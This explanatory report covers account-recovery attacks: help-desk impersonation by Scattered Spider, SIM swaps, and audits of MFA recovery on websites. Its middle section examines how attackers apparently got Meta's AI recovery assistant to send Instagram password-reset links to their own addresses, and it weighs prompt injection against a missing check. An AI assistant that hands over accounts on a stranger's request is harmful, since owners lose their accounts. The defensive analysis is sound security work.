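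The charges cover many targets besides the courts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, prosecutors link Jubair and his associates to about 120 intrusions and more than $115 million in ransom payments. These remain allegations, and his guilty plea in London does not cover them.

The newest American case involves a luxury jewellery retailer that the FBI calls Company F. In May 2025, callers posing as employees asked its help desk to reset their passwords and change the phones they used for MFA. Within two or three hours they had taken over three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators, according to the FBI complaint described in The Record's *Teen suspect in Scattered Spider hacks is extradited to US*. The callers demanded $8 million. The company refused and removed the intruders from its network, but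 still lost about $2 million to disruption, investigation and repair.

Cardiet (2026), in *The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook*, summarises the rest of the 35-page complaint. The intruders copied at least 77 gigabytes of data over three days, and the company's security team stopped them when they tried to deploy ransomware. Cardiet points out that their earlier activity would not necessarily have looked like an attack to a login system, because the logins were valid. She concludes that firms should watch behaviour after a login, which suits her employer, Vectra AI, a seller of software for spotting intruders at that stage. It is still a fair reading of this case, since the company kept its systems from being encrypted because somebody noticed what the intruders were doing. But they had already taken the data by then, and delaying the reset until the next day would have given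 the real employees a chance to object.

The U.S. Department of Justice announced on 1 July 2026 that Finland had extradited Peter Stokes, 19, to face charges over the attack (*Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*). He is presumed innocent.

### SIM swaps

A phone carrier can also expose its customers' accounts at other companies. In a SIM swap, the fraud that Lee and colleagues tested for, a carrier moves a customer's number to a criminal's SIM card without involving the customer or the websites that text codes to that number. CISA and its partners list SIM swaps among Scattered Spider's methods, alongside calls to corporate help desks. Noah Urban, a group member whom Cardiet connects to a SIM-swapping scheme, received a ten-year sentence in August 2025 and was ordered to pay $13 million in restitution, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

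An outsider also used a SIM swap to take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 9 January 2024 the account was used to announce falsely that the SEC had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin, and the price of bitcoin jumped. The SEC said two weeks later that someone had taken control of the phone number linked to the account and used it to reset the password.

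The account had MFA until July 2023, when SEC staff had trouble logging in and asked X's support team to turn it off. The request was legitimate and staff regained access, but nobody turned MFA back on until after the attack six months later. Eric Council, who had used a fake identity card to get the replacement SIM card in a shop, pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to 14 months in prison in May 2025.

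The exception had no automatic end. If support had switched MFA off for a day rather than indefinitely, the stolen phone number would probably not have been enough for the January break-in. A rule requiring help desks to verify every caller would not have prevented the break-in, because the caller was genuine.

### The cases side by side

The table includes the two British retailers and the SEC, although public evidence that an impostor obtained a help-desk reset is incomplete for the retailers, and there is none for the SEC.

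| Case | Who was impersonated | Who ran the desk | What was reset | Reported loss | How well attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesars, 2023 | Unclear; the wider campaign targeted top administrators | Outside IT support company | MFA, going by Okta's description of the campaign | Loyalty database; reported $15 million ransom | Company filing and Okta; no details of the call |
| Clorox, August 2023 | Employees, one of them in IT security | Cognizant | Passwords and MFA | About $380 million claimed | Plaintiff's allegations; Cognizant rejects the blame |
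| MGM, September 2023 | An employee | MGM's help desk, in press accounts | Password in press accounts; MFA in Okta's campaign | About $100 million in earnings, plus customer data | Strong for the loss, weaker for the call |
| SEC account on X, January 2024 | The user of a phone number, to the mobile carrier | X's support team; a carrier's shop | MFA switched off for the owner; later the number and password | False announcement that moved the bitcoin price | SEC statement and guilty plea |
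| Transport for London, 2024 | Unclear | TfL's help desk | Unclear | £29 million | Guilty pleas; press account of the entry |
| US federal courts, January 2025 | Another user of the courts' network | The courts' help desk | Password | Judge's email searched | Criminal charges, unproven |
| Marks and Spencer, April 2025 | Unclear | A third party was involved | Password, in press accounts | About £300 million in profit expected | Chairman's evidence to Parliament |
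| Co-op, April 2025 | An employee, in press accounts | Unclear | Password, in press accounts | £206 million in sales; data on 6.5 million members | Company figures; press account of the entry |
| Company F, May 2025 | Three employees, two of them IT administrators | The retailer's help desk | Passwords and MFA phones | About $2 million | Sworn FBI complaint, unproven |

In most of these cases, the evidence is strongest for the losses and weakest for the deception. Listed companies must tell investors about serious losses, but they have no similar duty to explain what a support worker asked a caller, and they have legal reasons not to. A designer of help-desk checks would want to know which checks the workers applied and how the callers got past them. Of these cases, only Clorox's lawsuit describes this in any detail, and it alleges that the agents made no checks.

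The nine cases are also not fully independent. Investigators associate several of them with Scattered Spider, a loose collection of mostly young English speakers, and Jubair appears in two. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect one group's habits. Other criminals can copy the method, however. ALPHV argued in its MGM statement that the group's techniques were public and fairly easy to imitate, which is probably true, although ALPHV was trying to cast doubt on who had attacked MGM. SecurityWeek noted in July 2026 that attacks claimed under the Scattered Spider name had continued into the first months of the year, but that none had been announced since. Arrests may have slowed the group, or its members may have dropped the name and carried on.

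### How many calls fail

None of these accounts gives the number of callers the help desk turned away. A failed call produces no loss for a company to disclose and usually no victim who might sue, and most workers who refuse an impostor probably never learn that he was one. The published cases are therefore all successful attacks, mostly on organisations large enough to attract a filing, a lawsuit or a prosecution. Small firms that lost one mailbox and quietly repaired the damage do not appear, so the typical loss is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

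The unknown number of failed attempts affects what a firm should do. US prosecutors link Scattered Spider to more than 100 intrusions but don't separate help-desk calls from SIM swaps and phishing messages. Suppose that 50 of them began with a reset. If half of all attempts succeed, the group made about 100 attempts, and the checks at most help desks are nearly worthless. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the group made about 5,000, and the checks usually work. News stories about the 50 break-ins would be the same in both cases. In the second case, a firm would gain more from sharing reports of failed attempts among its workers and with other firms than from making each check slightly stricter.

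Lee and colleagues measured a success rate by making the calls themselves, but prepaid phone accounts are a poor guide to corporate help desks. Company F's case allows a rough check. If each call had the 1 in 50 chance of success assumed for Hanna's help desk, three takeovers would need about 150 calls on average. According to the FBI, the callers made all three within three hours from two phone numbers, which would mean almost one call a minute. Unless the help desk ignored an extraordinary number of calls, the callers' chance of success was far higher than 1 in 50. However, they may have failed at many other companies before reaching Company F.

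## Case report of Meta's AI recovery assistant

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, reports that outsiders used a fault in an account recovery tool to reset other people's Instagram passwords. The spring 2026 break-ins are easier to measure than attacks made by phoning human help desks, because a company can check afterwards which accounts its support program reset.

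The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, used AI to help people who could not log in. A user could give it an email address and ask for a password reset link. Meta's systems should have checked that the address was tied to the account, but because of a bug they sent the link even when it was not. Whoever received the link could choose a new password and log in as the owner, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, Meta's name for MFA.

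According to Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach dates from 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. Thirty of them lived in Maine and 37 in Nebraska.

Meta counted users without MFA whose password the tool had reset and whose account an outsider had probably entered. It calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound, because some of those people may have been genuine owners using the tool as intended. SecurityWeek applies the same caution to the national total, whereas this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports it as "at least 20,225". Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report from internal Meta documents that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, that hackers breached 20,000 of these, and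 that more than 3,500 lost their usernames. The reporters do not explain the other 14,000 or so, which probably include accounts that the attackers could not enter after resetting the password.

Short usernames were a large part of the attraction because collectors pay thousands of dollars for them. Other hijackers wanted an audience and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of a senior US Space Force official. Someone also defaced the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed that hack but disputes that it happened through the recovery tool.

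The tool was part of a wider effort to automate support. Meta was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and released it on both Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would solve problems "from start to finish", including password resets. Most of these features were to come to Instagram later, but Meta had already begun to offer the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who could not log in to either service. Press reports treat this assistant and High Touch Support as the same product. They may be, but Meta's letter does not use the assistant's public name.

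### Persuasion or a missing check

Reuters reported that the attackers had persuaded Meta's chatbot. In a Reuters analysis, which Inside Retail published as *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, security experts blamed companies for giving AI systems sweeping authority over account recovery while people can still manipulate those systems. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the incident a prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives a language model text that it wrongly follows as an instruction. A model receives its operator's rules and a stranger's request as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

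Meta denies that this was the cause. The company wrote to Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug lay "in a separate code path". In Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson also said that internal checks had failed and the AI agent was not responsible. Meta has an interest in this explanation, because it had just introduced chatbots that serve other companies' customers. But it also has strong reasons not to mislead an attorney general, and the other evidence is mostly consistent with its account. In the conversation described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the request is short and polite, with no invented emergency and no attempt to wear the assistant down. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, doubts that this counts as prompt injection and thinks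 Meta had simply given a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

Meta's defence that the assistant worked "as intended" implies that Meta designed it to accept any address a user typed and relied on a later step to catch the wrong ones. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, the assistant sent a code to the new address and asked the user to repeat it, and TechCrunch confirmed that the code arrived in the hacker's own mailbox. The code proved only that the user controlled the new mailbox, not that they owned the account. It would have been a sensible way to catch typing errors by a user who had already logged in.

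Meta has not published the assistant's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model could have refused. If it could, a better model might have stopped some of the attacks despite the bug. The Instagram attackers seem to have needed very little trickery, but trickery is a reasonable worry about support bots in general. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security (2026) that support bots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

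### The confused deputy

The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, describes the incident as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy has more authority than the person asking for its help, and uses that authority for them without confirming that they are entitled to the result.

A hotel porter with a master key can be a confused deputy. A stranger asks him to open room 12, saying that he left his key inside. The lock accepts the porter's key because he may open every room, and it doesn't record who asked. The stranger gets into a room he could not have opened himself, even though all the hotel's locks work.

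An Instagram user who is not logged in cannot change an account's email address or password. The assistant could start those changes on users' accounts because it needed to help people who were locked out. It was authorized to request them from Meta's other systems, but the person in the chat also had to be authorized, and the bug removed the step that checked this.

The usual fix is to let the deputy act only with the requester's own rights. A program that handles files for Hanna, for example, should open only the files that Hanna may open. This works badly for account recovery, because neither a locked-out owner nor an impostor has any rights in the system. The deputy must have more authority than the person it serves, so safety depends on what that person must prove before the deputy uses that authority. Human help desks have the same difficulty. Okta's advice to stop ordinary support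 staff from changing administrators' accounts reduced the number of accounts those staff could change, but they still had more authority than the people they served.

### A check that the assistant cannot waive

If the press is right that the attackers persuaded the model, Meta could train it to be harder to persuade, which would lower each attempt's chance of success. As the earlier arithmetic shows, that gives little protection against someone who can make thousands of attempts. A rule in the reset system, which no conversation can alter, would stop every attempt that fails it, however convincing the story.

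If Meta is right instead, the assistant worked as intended but the rule was missing, so the fix is to restore the rule. Either way, the decisive check has to run outside the conversation, in ordinary software that the assistant can call but not overrule. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the email address already on file or to a device the owner has already verified.

In the safest version, the assistant cannot supply an address. It can ask the reset system to contact an account's owner, and the reset system looks up the address. Even if an impostor completely fools the assistant, the real owner gets an unexpected email. This design also removes the need to compare two addresses, the check that failed at Meta.

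Sending recovery messages only to the address on file can lock out honest users. Some no longer have that mailbox, and others have lost their account to a hijacker who changed the address, so the message would go to the thief. Meta seems to have planned for this. In its letter, it describes the wrongly accepted addresses as "not previously associated with the account", which suggests that the check should have allowed older addresses as well as the current one. Allowing older addresses helps owners whose accounts were hijacked, but it also means that a mailbox the owner abandoned years ago can be used to recover the account.

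Users who can't access their old mailbox need another way to prove their identity. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) mentions an optional selfie video and better recognition of familiar devices and locations. Location is weak evidence because software can disguise it. The Decoder repeats The CyberSec Guru's claim that attackers sometimes fooled the selfie check with generated video. Meta's letter does not mention this, and the only source for the claim is that blog.

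A check outside the conversation can also fail. Meta evidently meant to have one, and it failed for about six weeks. The rule was at least easy to monitor, because no reset link should go to an address with no connection to the account. An alarm on the first such link could have exposed the bug on the first day of the attack. A human help desk has no equivalent, because nobody can automatically count the callers who lied.

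### Accounts with MFA

The attackers probably did not bypass two-factor authentication, although The Decoder reported a complete bypass. Meta wrote to Nebraska that an outsider with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published the method also said that it failed against accounts with MFA. Their agreement with Meta is good evidence, because hackers who advertise a method would normally exaggerate its power. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on these protected accounts without getting in, which may explain the confusion.

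Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, said someone had taken over a secondary account of hers even though it had MFA. Meta's figure of 20,225 excludes accounts with MFA by definition, so it cannot show whether attackers also used the assistant to take over such accounts. Wong's account may have been taken over in some other way, such as a SIM swap.

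Because anyone could replace the password, an account with a password and a texted code had only the code to protect it. The code still kept attackers out because Meta's tool could reset passwords but not the second factor. The callers who attacked Okta's customers and Company F obtained an MFA reset as well. If Meta had also let its assistant remove a lost phone from an account, a natural request from a locked-out user, the same bug might have opened the accounts protected by MFA too.

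### When the fault closed

Meta's letter says the company disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attack, and cancelled all outstanding reset links. The Decoder reports an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May, but the letter is the better source because Meta wrote it later and for a regulator. Meta does not explain how it found the fault. Krebs on Security reports that instructions for the method were circulating on Telegram by 31 May and that hijackers defaced prominent accounts that weekend, so publicity may well have alerted Meta before its own monitoring did.

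On 1 June Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that more users lost their accounts the following day and that members of the same Telegram channels said the method still worked. According to Android Authority, some of them claimed that Meta had only removed a button and that programs could still reach the faulty system behind it. Meta contradicts this in its letter, which describes removing the vulnerable code path itself.

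Some of the later reports may have been side effects of the clean-up. Meta put every potentially affected account behind a compulsory security check and told users to reset their passwords, which an owner who had heard the news could easily mistake for a hijacking. Other reports may have come from owners discovering an earlier theft. Neither explanation accounts for the claims on Telegram, which nobody has confirmed. Meta had switched the tool off by 1 June, but its letter four days later still listed repairing the address check as something it would do before relaunching.

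It is less certain when the misuse began. Meta gives 17 April, but Engadget repeats a report by 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, the month the assistant launched. Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered it in May. Meta's date deserves the most weight because Meta can check its own records, although it may have missed early cases that looked like ordinary resets.

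### A program and a person at the same desk

Human agents can also fail to verify a requester's identity, as phone carriers' staff did in Lee and colleagues' test calls. The Next Web's claim that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity is therefore too generous. The real differences between human and AI agents are in what happens after the first mistake.

| | Human help desk | Meta's recovery tool |
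|---|---|---|
| Attempts | One caller per worker, during the desk's hours | Many conversations at once, at any hour |
| Speed | Three accounts in two to three hours at Company F | Meta advertises replies in under five seconds for its assistant |
| Consistency | One worker may refuse what another allows | The same fault for every account without MFA |
| Suspicion | Any worker may notice something odd | Only if the company builds an alarm |
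| Repair | Retrain every worker, including contractors' staff | Switch off one tool in a day |
| Record of the damage | Often incomplete | A list of reset accounts |

If each call took 15 minutes, one caller would need about 8,500 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to reset 34,000 accounts by phone. Herley argues that this kind of labour protects most ordinary users. The bug made it unnecessary. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) compares the fault to a support worker who makes the same mistake around the clock for anyone who discovers it.

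The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days between Meta's two dates, though the attacks were probably concentrated near the end. If human workers had made the same mistake, and each fraudulent reset had a 1% chance of making one of them suspicious enough to raise an alarm that the company acted on, the alarm would have come after about 100 resets on average. Even workers who seldom notice fraud can therefore provide a safeguard over many resets, which a program with no way to raise an alarm cannot.

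Meta had technology that could have raised an alarm. The March announcement that introduced the assistant also described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location followed by a password change and profile edits. Some of the hijacked accounts must have shown a similar pattern. It is not publicly known whether the system missed them or flagged them without anyone connecting the cases.

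User complaints can also alert a company to a fault in its recovery process, but they may have worked badly here. Victims told 404 Media that they could not get past the automated support to a human. A company that replaces its support staff loses the people who would have taken reports of hijacked accounts, so it may learn of such a fault later.

### What Meta changed

Meta at first objected to calling the incident a data breach, saying that nobody had intruded into its systems. By 5 June it was filing breach notifications. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying the people affected. Meta also promised the attorneys general a comprehensive review of similar recovery processes across its platforms. The CyberSec Guru had also reported a possible weakness in Facebook's recovery process.

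According to the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta paused only one experiment, a password chat for Instagram, and left all its other AI products running. That is defensible if the fault really was a missing address check and the review covers every other route by which an assistant can reach the reset system. On its *Customer support* page in September 2026, Meta still advertised the assistant for password resets on Facebook and promised the same for Instagram soon, but did not mention whether High Touch Support had returned.

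Meta defends automation by pointing to the owners it helps. Isaac and Tan report its claim that AI agents raised the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. Meta was more careful in its announcement that December, which described a relative rise of more than 30% in the success rate, without giving the rate itself, and listed several improvements, including clearer alerts and the selfie video. A rise from 10% to just over 13% would fit that description, as would one from 60% to just over 78%. The support assistant was then only in testing, so it can hardly deserve much of the credit. Faster recovery benefits people who have lost their accounts, but Meta has not published the figures needed to weigh that benefit against 20,225 possible takeovers.

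## Audits of what websites do when the second factor is lost

The Instagram break-ins came from a bug in one company's recovery tool. On many other websites, recovery undid the protection of MFA while working as the company intended. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) provide the fullest evidence in *We've Disabled MFA for You*. They read what 1,303 websites told users who had lost their second factor, then opened accounts on 71 sites and tried to get back in without it.

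### What websites told users

The researchers started with a volunteer-run directory of sites that support MFA and kept those in English or German. They searched each site's public help pages, followed links such as "Trouble logging in?", and recorded every recovery procedure they found. They ignored pages that require a login because a locked-out user cannot read them.

| Recovery procedure on public help pages | Sites | Share of 1,303 |
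|---|---|---|
| Contact the site's support staff | 491 | 37.68% |
| Use a recovery code saved in advance | 451 | 34.61% |
| Contact a local administrator, for example at a university | 159 | 12.20% |
| Use another MFA method already set up | 150 | 11.51% |
| Receive a text or call on a backup phone number | 78 | 5.99% |
| Use a backup email address | 49 | 3.76% |
| Send a photo or official identity document | 30 | 2.30% |
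| Answer security questions | 16 | 1.23% |
| No procedure documented | 321 | 24.64% |

The typical site offered one recovery procedure, though some offered several. The most common procedure was to contact support, where a worker had to decide whether the person asking was the account's owner, as at Hanna's help desk. A quarter of the sites published nothing about recovery, so their users could learn how it worked only by losing the second factor.

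Of the 1,303 sites, 179 accepted a security key for MFA, but none offered one as a recovery procedure. The researchers suspect that the sites consider keys hard to use and easy to lose. Most of the 179 also required anyone who registered a key to set up another MFA method, but did not require this for phone apps or texted codes. A user who bought a key for protection against fake websites therefore usually had to keep a weaker method as well.

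About 44% of the sites belonged to technical categories, whose operators probably think more about MFA than most, so recovery may be worse documented elsewhere. Help pages also don't reliably describe what a site does. Amft and colleagues tested recovery on 71 sites, and it never matched the documentation perfectly.

### Testing recovery on 71 accounts

The 71 sites were 28 of the most popular in the directory, 27 chosen at random and 16 chosen by hand, mostly for unusual recovery rules. In August and September 2022 the researchers opened a free account on each site and turned on the first MFA method it listed. They did only what the site's setup instructions required, since earlier research had found that most users behave this way. A week later they tried to log in as if they had lost both the second factor and any recovery codes. If the site had no automated procedure for this, they wrote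 to its support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

They still knew the password and could still read the email account they had registered with. The test therefore measured what a site required of someone who had only the password and the mailbox. A real owner who has lost a phone is often in that position, and so is an intruder who has broken into the owner's email.

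The support staff did not know they were taking part in research. An ethics board approved the deception. The researchers sent each site only one request, avoided sites run by volunteers, and told every service about the study afterwards. They removed four sites that declined to take part.

The researchers regained access to 37 accounts (52%) and lost 30 (42%). Four sites never replied.

Access to the mailbox was enough at 26 of the 37 sites. Some of these sites sent a code or link, and others asked the researchers to confirm by email that they wanted MFA removed. Six of the accounts had used emailed codes as the second factor, so the researchers had not really lost it. Without those six, the mailbox was enough at 20 of 65 sites, or 31%, a fairer estimate of how often it replaced a different second factor.

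Ten sites restored access because the researchers knew facts about the account, such as the date they created it, their organisation's address or the places they usually logged in from. Many of these facts were public or could be found in the mailbox. One site accepted answers to security questions. Four sites switched off MFA after the first message without asking for anything.

Three sites disabled MFA after a hold period of 3 to 14 days. They sent several warnings to the registered email address, where an impostor who controlled the mailbox could delete them.

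### Why the other accounts stayed locked

Thirteen sites asked for proof such as a government identity card or a bank receipt, which the researchers refused to send. Ten refused on principle to admit anyone without the original second factor or the recovery procedure set up in advance. The researchers could not reach support at six others, in some cases because only paying customers could contact it.

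A real owner might have recovered more accounts. If all 13 sites that asked for documents had accepted them, an owner willing to send them would have recovered 50 of the 71 accounts (70%). An owner who had kept a recovery code could probably have met the requirements of some of the ten strict sites too. But someone whose wallet really was in the backpack might have no identity card to show.

Amft and colleagues advise against asking for identity documents in most cases, partly because some users give false details at signup to protect their privacy. They also recommend that sites requiring documents tell users so at setup.

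The sites' handling of recovery codes is more worrying. The researchers had stored codes from 39 sites and pretended to have lost them, and 22 of these sites let them in anyway. When they asked for help, only ten of the 71 sites mentioned the recovery procedure the user had already set up, and one of those ten dropped the requirement when told that the codes were missing too. Recovery codes still help an owner who is locked out, but they don't stop an impostor who can persuade support staff to waive them.

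Some support staff let the researchers back in because the account was nearly empty and they saw no harm in it, while others told them to open a new account because little would be lost. Nine sites restored access after explicitly warning that they would not, and six accounts were lost without any warning. Warnings that a site does not enforce may scare honest users away from MFA without deterring an impostor who simply asks for access.

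Two sites built for businesses asked the account's owner to approve the request. The researchers were the account's only user, so the help request and the approval request went through the same mailbox, and they approved their own request. At a company with a separate administrator, the approval request would have gone to someone else, but a one-person business would have had no such protection.

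These were free accounts that the researchers had barely used, so support staff may have been less strict than they would be with an account that had years of purchases. The researchers could not open accounts on 111 other sites, including banks that required a contract and services that asked for an identity document at signup. The sample leaves out many of the sites with the strictest checks. Even so, 42 of the 71 sites needed payment details before a user could do anything useful with the account, and the researchers regained half of those accounts.

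### A second team's results

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023) ran almost the same test in *Adventures in Recovery Land*. They turned on MFA at 78 popular services without adding a backup, then tried to get in without the second factor while keeping access to their email. They regained 52.6% of the accounts, compared with the 52.1% that Amft and colleagues reported.

The two success rates match so closely partly by luck. Even with random samples of this size, each figure would have a margin of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points, and neither sample was random. Both teams chose popular sites that let anyone open an account, so some sites may appear in both studies. Still, the match makes it unlikely that the success rate is due to one team's choice of sites or wording of support requests.

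Gerlitz and colleagues found that 28 of the 78 services they studied did not mention during setup that a user might lose the second factor. Only 16 made users save a backup before they could finish. When the researchers later tried to log in without the second factor, 14 services neither linked to any help nor suggested using a backup. Similarly, Amft and colleagues found that only six of the 39 sites that issued recovery codes tried to check that the user had saved them.

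### What the second factor was worth

Amft and colleagues conclude that many sites reduced the security of MFA to that of the user's email. Suppose Hanna's account at an online shop requires a password and a code from her phone app. A thief who finds her password in a leaked database cannot log in without the code, so MFA stops the attacks that are easiest to automate, in which a program tries leaked passwords on many sites. But a thief who can read Hanna's email can usually reset her password. If the shop will also remove the phone app based on an email alone, access to her email is enough to get into the account.

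*The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) examined how sites handle a forgotten password, rather than a lost second factor. Between August and October 2024, the researchers tested 50 major shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email sites. MFA was available on 33 of them and required on only one. The researchers turned it on, logged out and pretended to have forgotten the password. At 18 of the 33 sites (54.5%), they could set a new password using email alone. Only 12 sites asked for two factors.

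A password reset does not defeat MFA by itself, because the site should still ask for the second factor at the next login. It does defeat MFA when the same thing serves for both. Wang and colleagues show this by writing each site's rules as logic. Let P stand for the password, S for control of the phone number that receives texted codes, and X for access to the account. A login with a password and a texted code follows the rule:

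P and S together give X

If the site also resets passwords by text, it has a further rule:

S gives P

Anyone who has S can therefore obtain P, and the two together give X, so the rules simplify to "S gives X", which is a single-factor login. The user still logs in with a password and a code, but an attacker needs only the phone number. Wang and colleagues found cases like this on major sites.

Twelve of the 33 sites accepted an emailed code as the second factor, and 18 allowed a password reset by email alone. At any site that did both, an attacker with access to the user's mailbox could reset the password and pass the second-factor check.

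The two audits can't be combined to estimate how many websites a thief could enter with only a mailbox, because they tested different failures on different sites. Amft and colleagues tested recovery when the user knows the password but has lost the second factor, while Wang and colleagues tested recovery when the user has forgotten the password but still has the second factor. A site may be lax about one and strict about the other. Wang and colleagues also misreport the earlier result, writing that 52.1% of the accounts could be recovered with email access alone. Email access alone was enough for 26 of 71 accounts (37%), and 52.1% is the share recovered by any means.

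For most people, email security matters more than the MFA settings of a shop or a streaming service. The mailbox has its own recovery procedure, and anyone who gets through it can also get into every account that depends on the mailbox.

### Weaker logins beside strong ones

Passwordless login needed a recovery method that did not bring passwords back. In 2021, Kunke and colleagues scored twelve candidates against 23 criteria covering ease of use, cost and practicality, and resistance to attacks such as theft and phishing. They did not test the methods with users or on live websites. They concluded that sites should replace the recovery methods in wide use, but the alternatives had problems too. For example, a PIN protects Germany's electronic identity card if someone steals it, but using the card for login required extra software.

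One of the twelve methods copied keys from one device to another, much as passkey syncing does now. Most websites instead kept the password, which was easier.

The earlier position paper found that popular sites supporting passwordless login in 2021 also let users choose another method. Wang and colleagues found little change three years later. Of the sites they tested, 15 accepted a passkey for ordinary login, and all 15 also accepted a password. Fourteen sites accepted a passkey when the user had turned on MFA, and all of these also accepted a password with a code.

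The largest count comes from *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026), which used a program to look for signs of passkey support on the login pages of the 100,000 most popular websites, as ranked in March 2025. The program found 9,397 sites with passkey support. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. Most sites offered passkeys in addition to passwords and older forms of MFA. The program missed about one in eight sites on a hand-made list of passkey supporters, often because the option appeared only after signup, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

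On such a site, an attacker can still try the password and code, or the password reset, even if the owner always logs in with her passkey. An owner who loses her passkey falls back on the same methods, so she may never need a special recovery procedure. The findings about mailboxes therefore also apply to many accounts with passkeys.

Sites also differ in whether they accept a passkey as a complete MFA login. Ten of the 14 did, because the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN. The other four counted it as a single factor and asked for another.

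Much of the passkey support in the census came from outside login providers. When a site offers a "Sign in with Google" button, Google tells the site who has logged in, but not whether they used a passkey or a password. The site also depends on Google's recovery procedure, which it did not design and cannot test. That is probably an improvement for a small shop whose own support staff would switch off MFA on request. But it makes recovery of the Google account more valuable to an attacker, because success opens many sites.

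### Whether practice has improved

Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bonneau and Preibusch in which 80% of 150 sites let users reset a password by email, and a 2018 study by Li and colleagues in which 89% of 239 sites did so with email alone. In Wang and colleagues' own tests in 2024, with MFA switched off, the figure was 43 of 48 sites (90%). The studies chose their sites differently, so the rise may not be real, but they show no sign that sites have moved away from email.

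No comparable record exists for recovery after the loss of a second factor. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests by Amft and Gerlitz and their colleagues, so the 52% figure describes practice at the time of those tests. Some sites may have tightened their procedures since. The help-desk attacks of 2023 and 2025 gave them reason to, although those attacks mainly targeted companies' own staff.

The closest thing to an update is *Lost & Found*, a talk by the security researchers Rao and Sonkeri (2025). They examined automated recovery on 22 popular sites that support MFA and found at least one security issue on every site. The issues include recoveries that did not require the second factor, which is the most important weakness here, but also milder faults such as a missing activity log. The slides do not give the number of sites with each fault. The result is consistent with little improvement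 since 2022, but it cannot show how much recovery has changed.

Rao and Sonkeri recommend that sites require two factors for every recovery and, after a successful one, end all existing sessions and alert the owner through several channels. They also point out that the person abusing recovery is often someone close to the victim, such as a partner or stalker. A partner may know the PIN of the victim's phone, where the mailbox is always open, and a site that relies on email for recovery cannot distinguish that partner from the owner.

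Some large companies check more than whether the user controls the mailbox. *There's More Than Just Login Protection* reports that Amazon, Google and LinkedIn also assess the risk of each recovery request. If a request looks suspicious, the service asks for more proof or blocks it. The audits could therefore underestimate these companies' security, because a researcher recovering her own account from her usual computer looks like the real owner, while an intruder making the same request from another country might fail. Wang and colleagues left risk checks out of their study because outsiders can seldom tell how a site applies them.

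Newer figures are lacking partly because recovery is difficult to audit at scale. Bhardwaj and Sastry could cover 100,000 sites because their program only looked at login pages and never opened an account. Testing recovery means creating accounts by hand, waiting, and sometimes deceiving support staff. Amft and colleagues excluded 20 sites because the sites' terms of service prohibited the test. Wang and colleagues did not contact support, so their results don't show what a support worker might agree to. A company can test its own recovery process far more easily than outsiders can, but Rao and Sonkeri note that conventional security testing mostly leaves out such weaknesses.

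Passkey recovery is the largest gap in these audits. Amft and colleagues tested 71 accounts, only one of which used a security key, before Google and Apple offered passkeys for their own accounts. There appears to be no published audit in which researchers lost every device holding a synced passkey and then tried to recover the account.

Only a description of how passkey recovery should work is available. According to Blessing and colleagues, a user with a new phone must first log in to the Apple or Google account and then enter the unlock code of a device that held the passkeys. Apple's hardware limits the number of guesses at the code. An intruder who talks his way into the cloud account should therefore be unable to fetch the passkeys without that code. But if it is a Google account, he may be able to read its Gmail inbox, and many websites would let him reset a password from there without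 a passkey.

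## Experiments on telling a real requester from an impostor

The most common recovery procedure on the websites that Amft and colleagues audited was to contact support, where a person decides whether the requester owns the account. That person can ask questions, listen to the requester's voice, look at their face on a video call or ask someone who knows the owner. Researchers have tested how well each kind of evidence separates owners from impostors, mostly with volunteers and website users rather than help-desk workers.

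### What the caller knows

In 2008, users of the four most popular webmail services could reset a forgotten password by answering a personal question. That year someone broke into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president. The student accused of the break-in said he had found the answers online in less than an hour, according to the technology magazine CIO.

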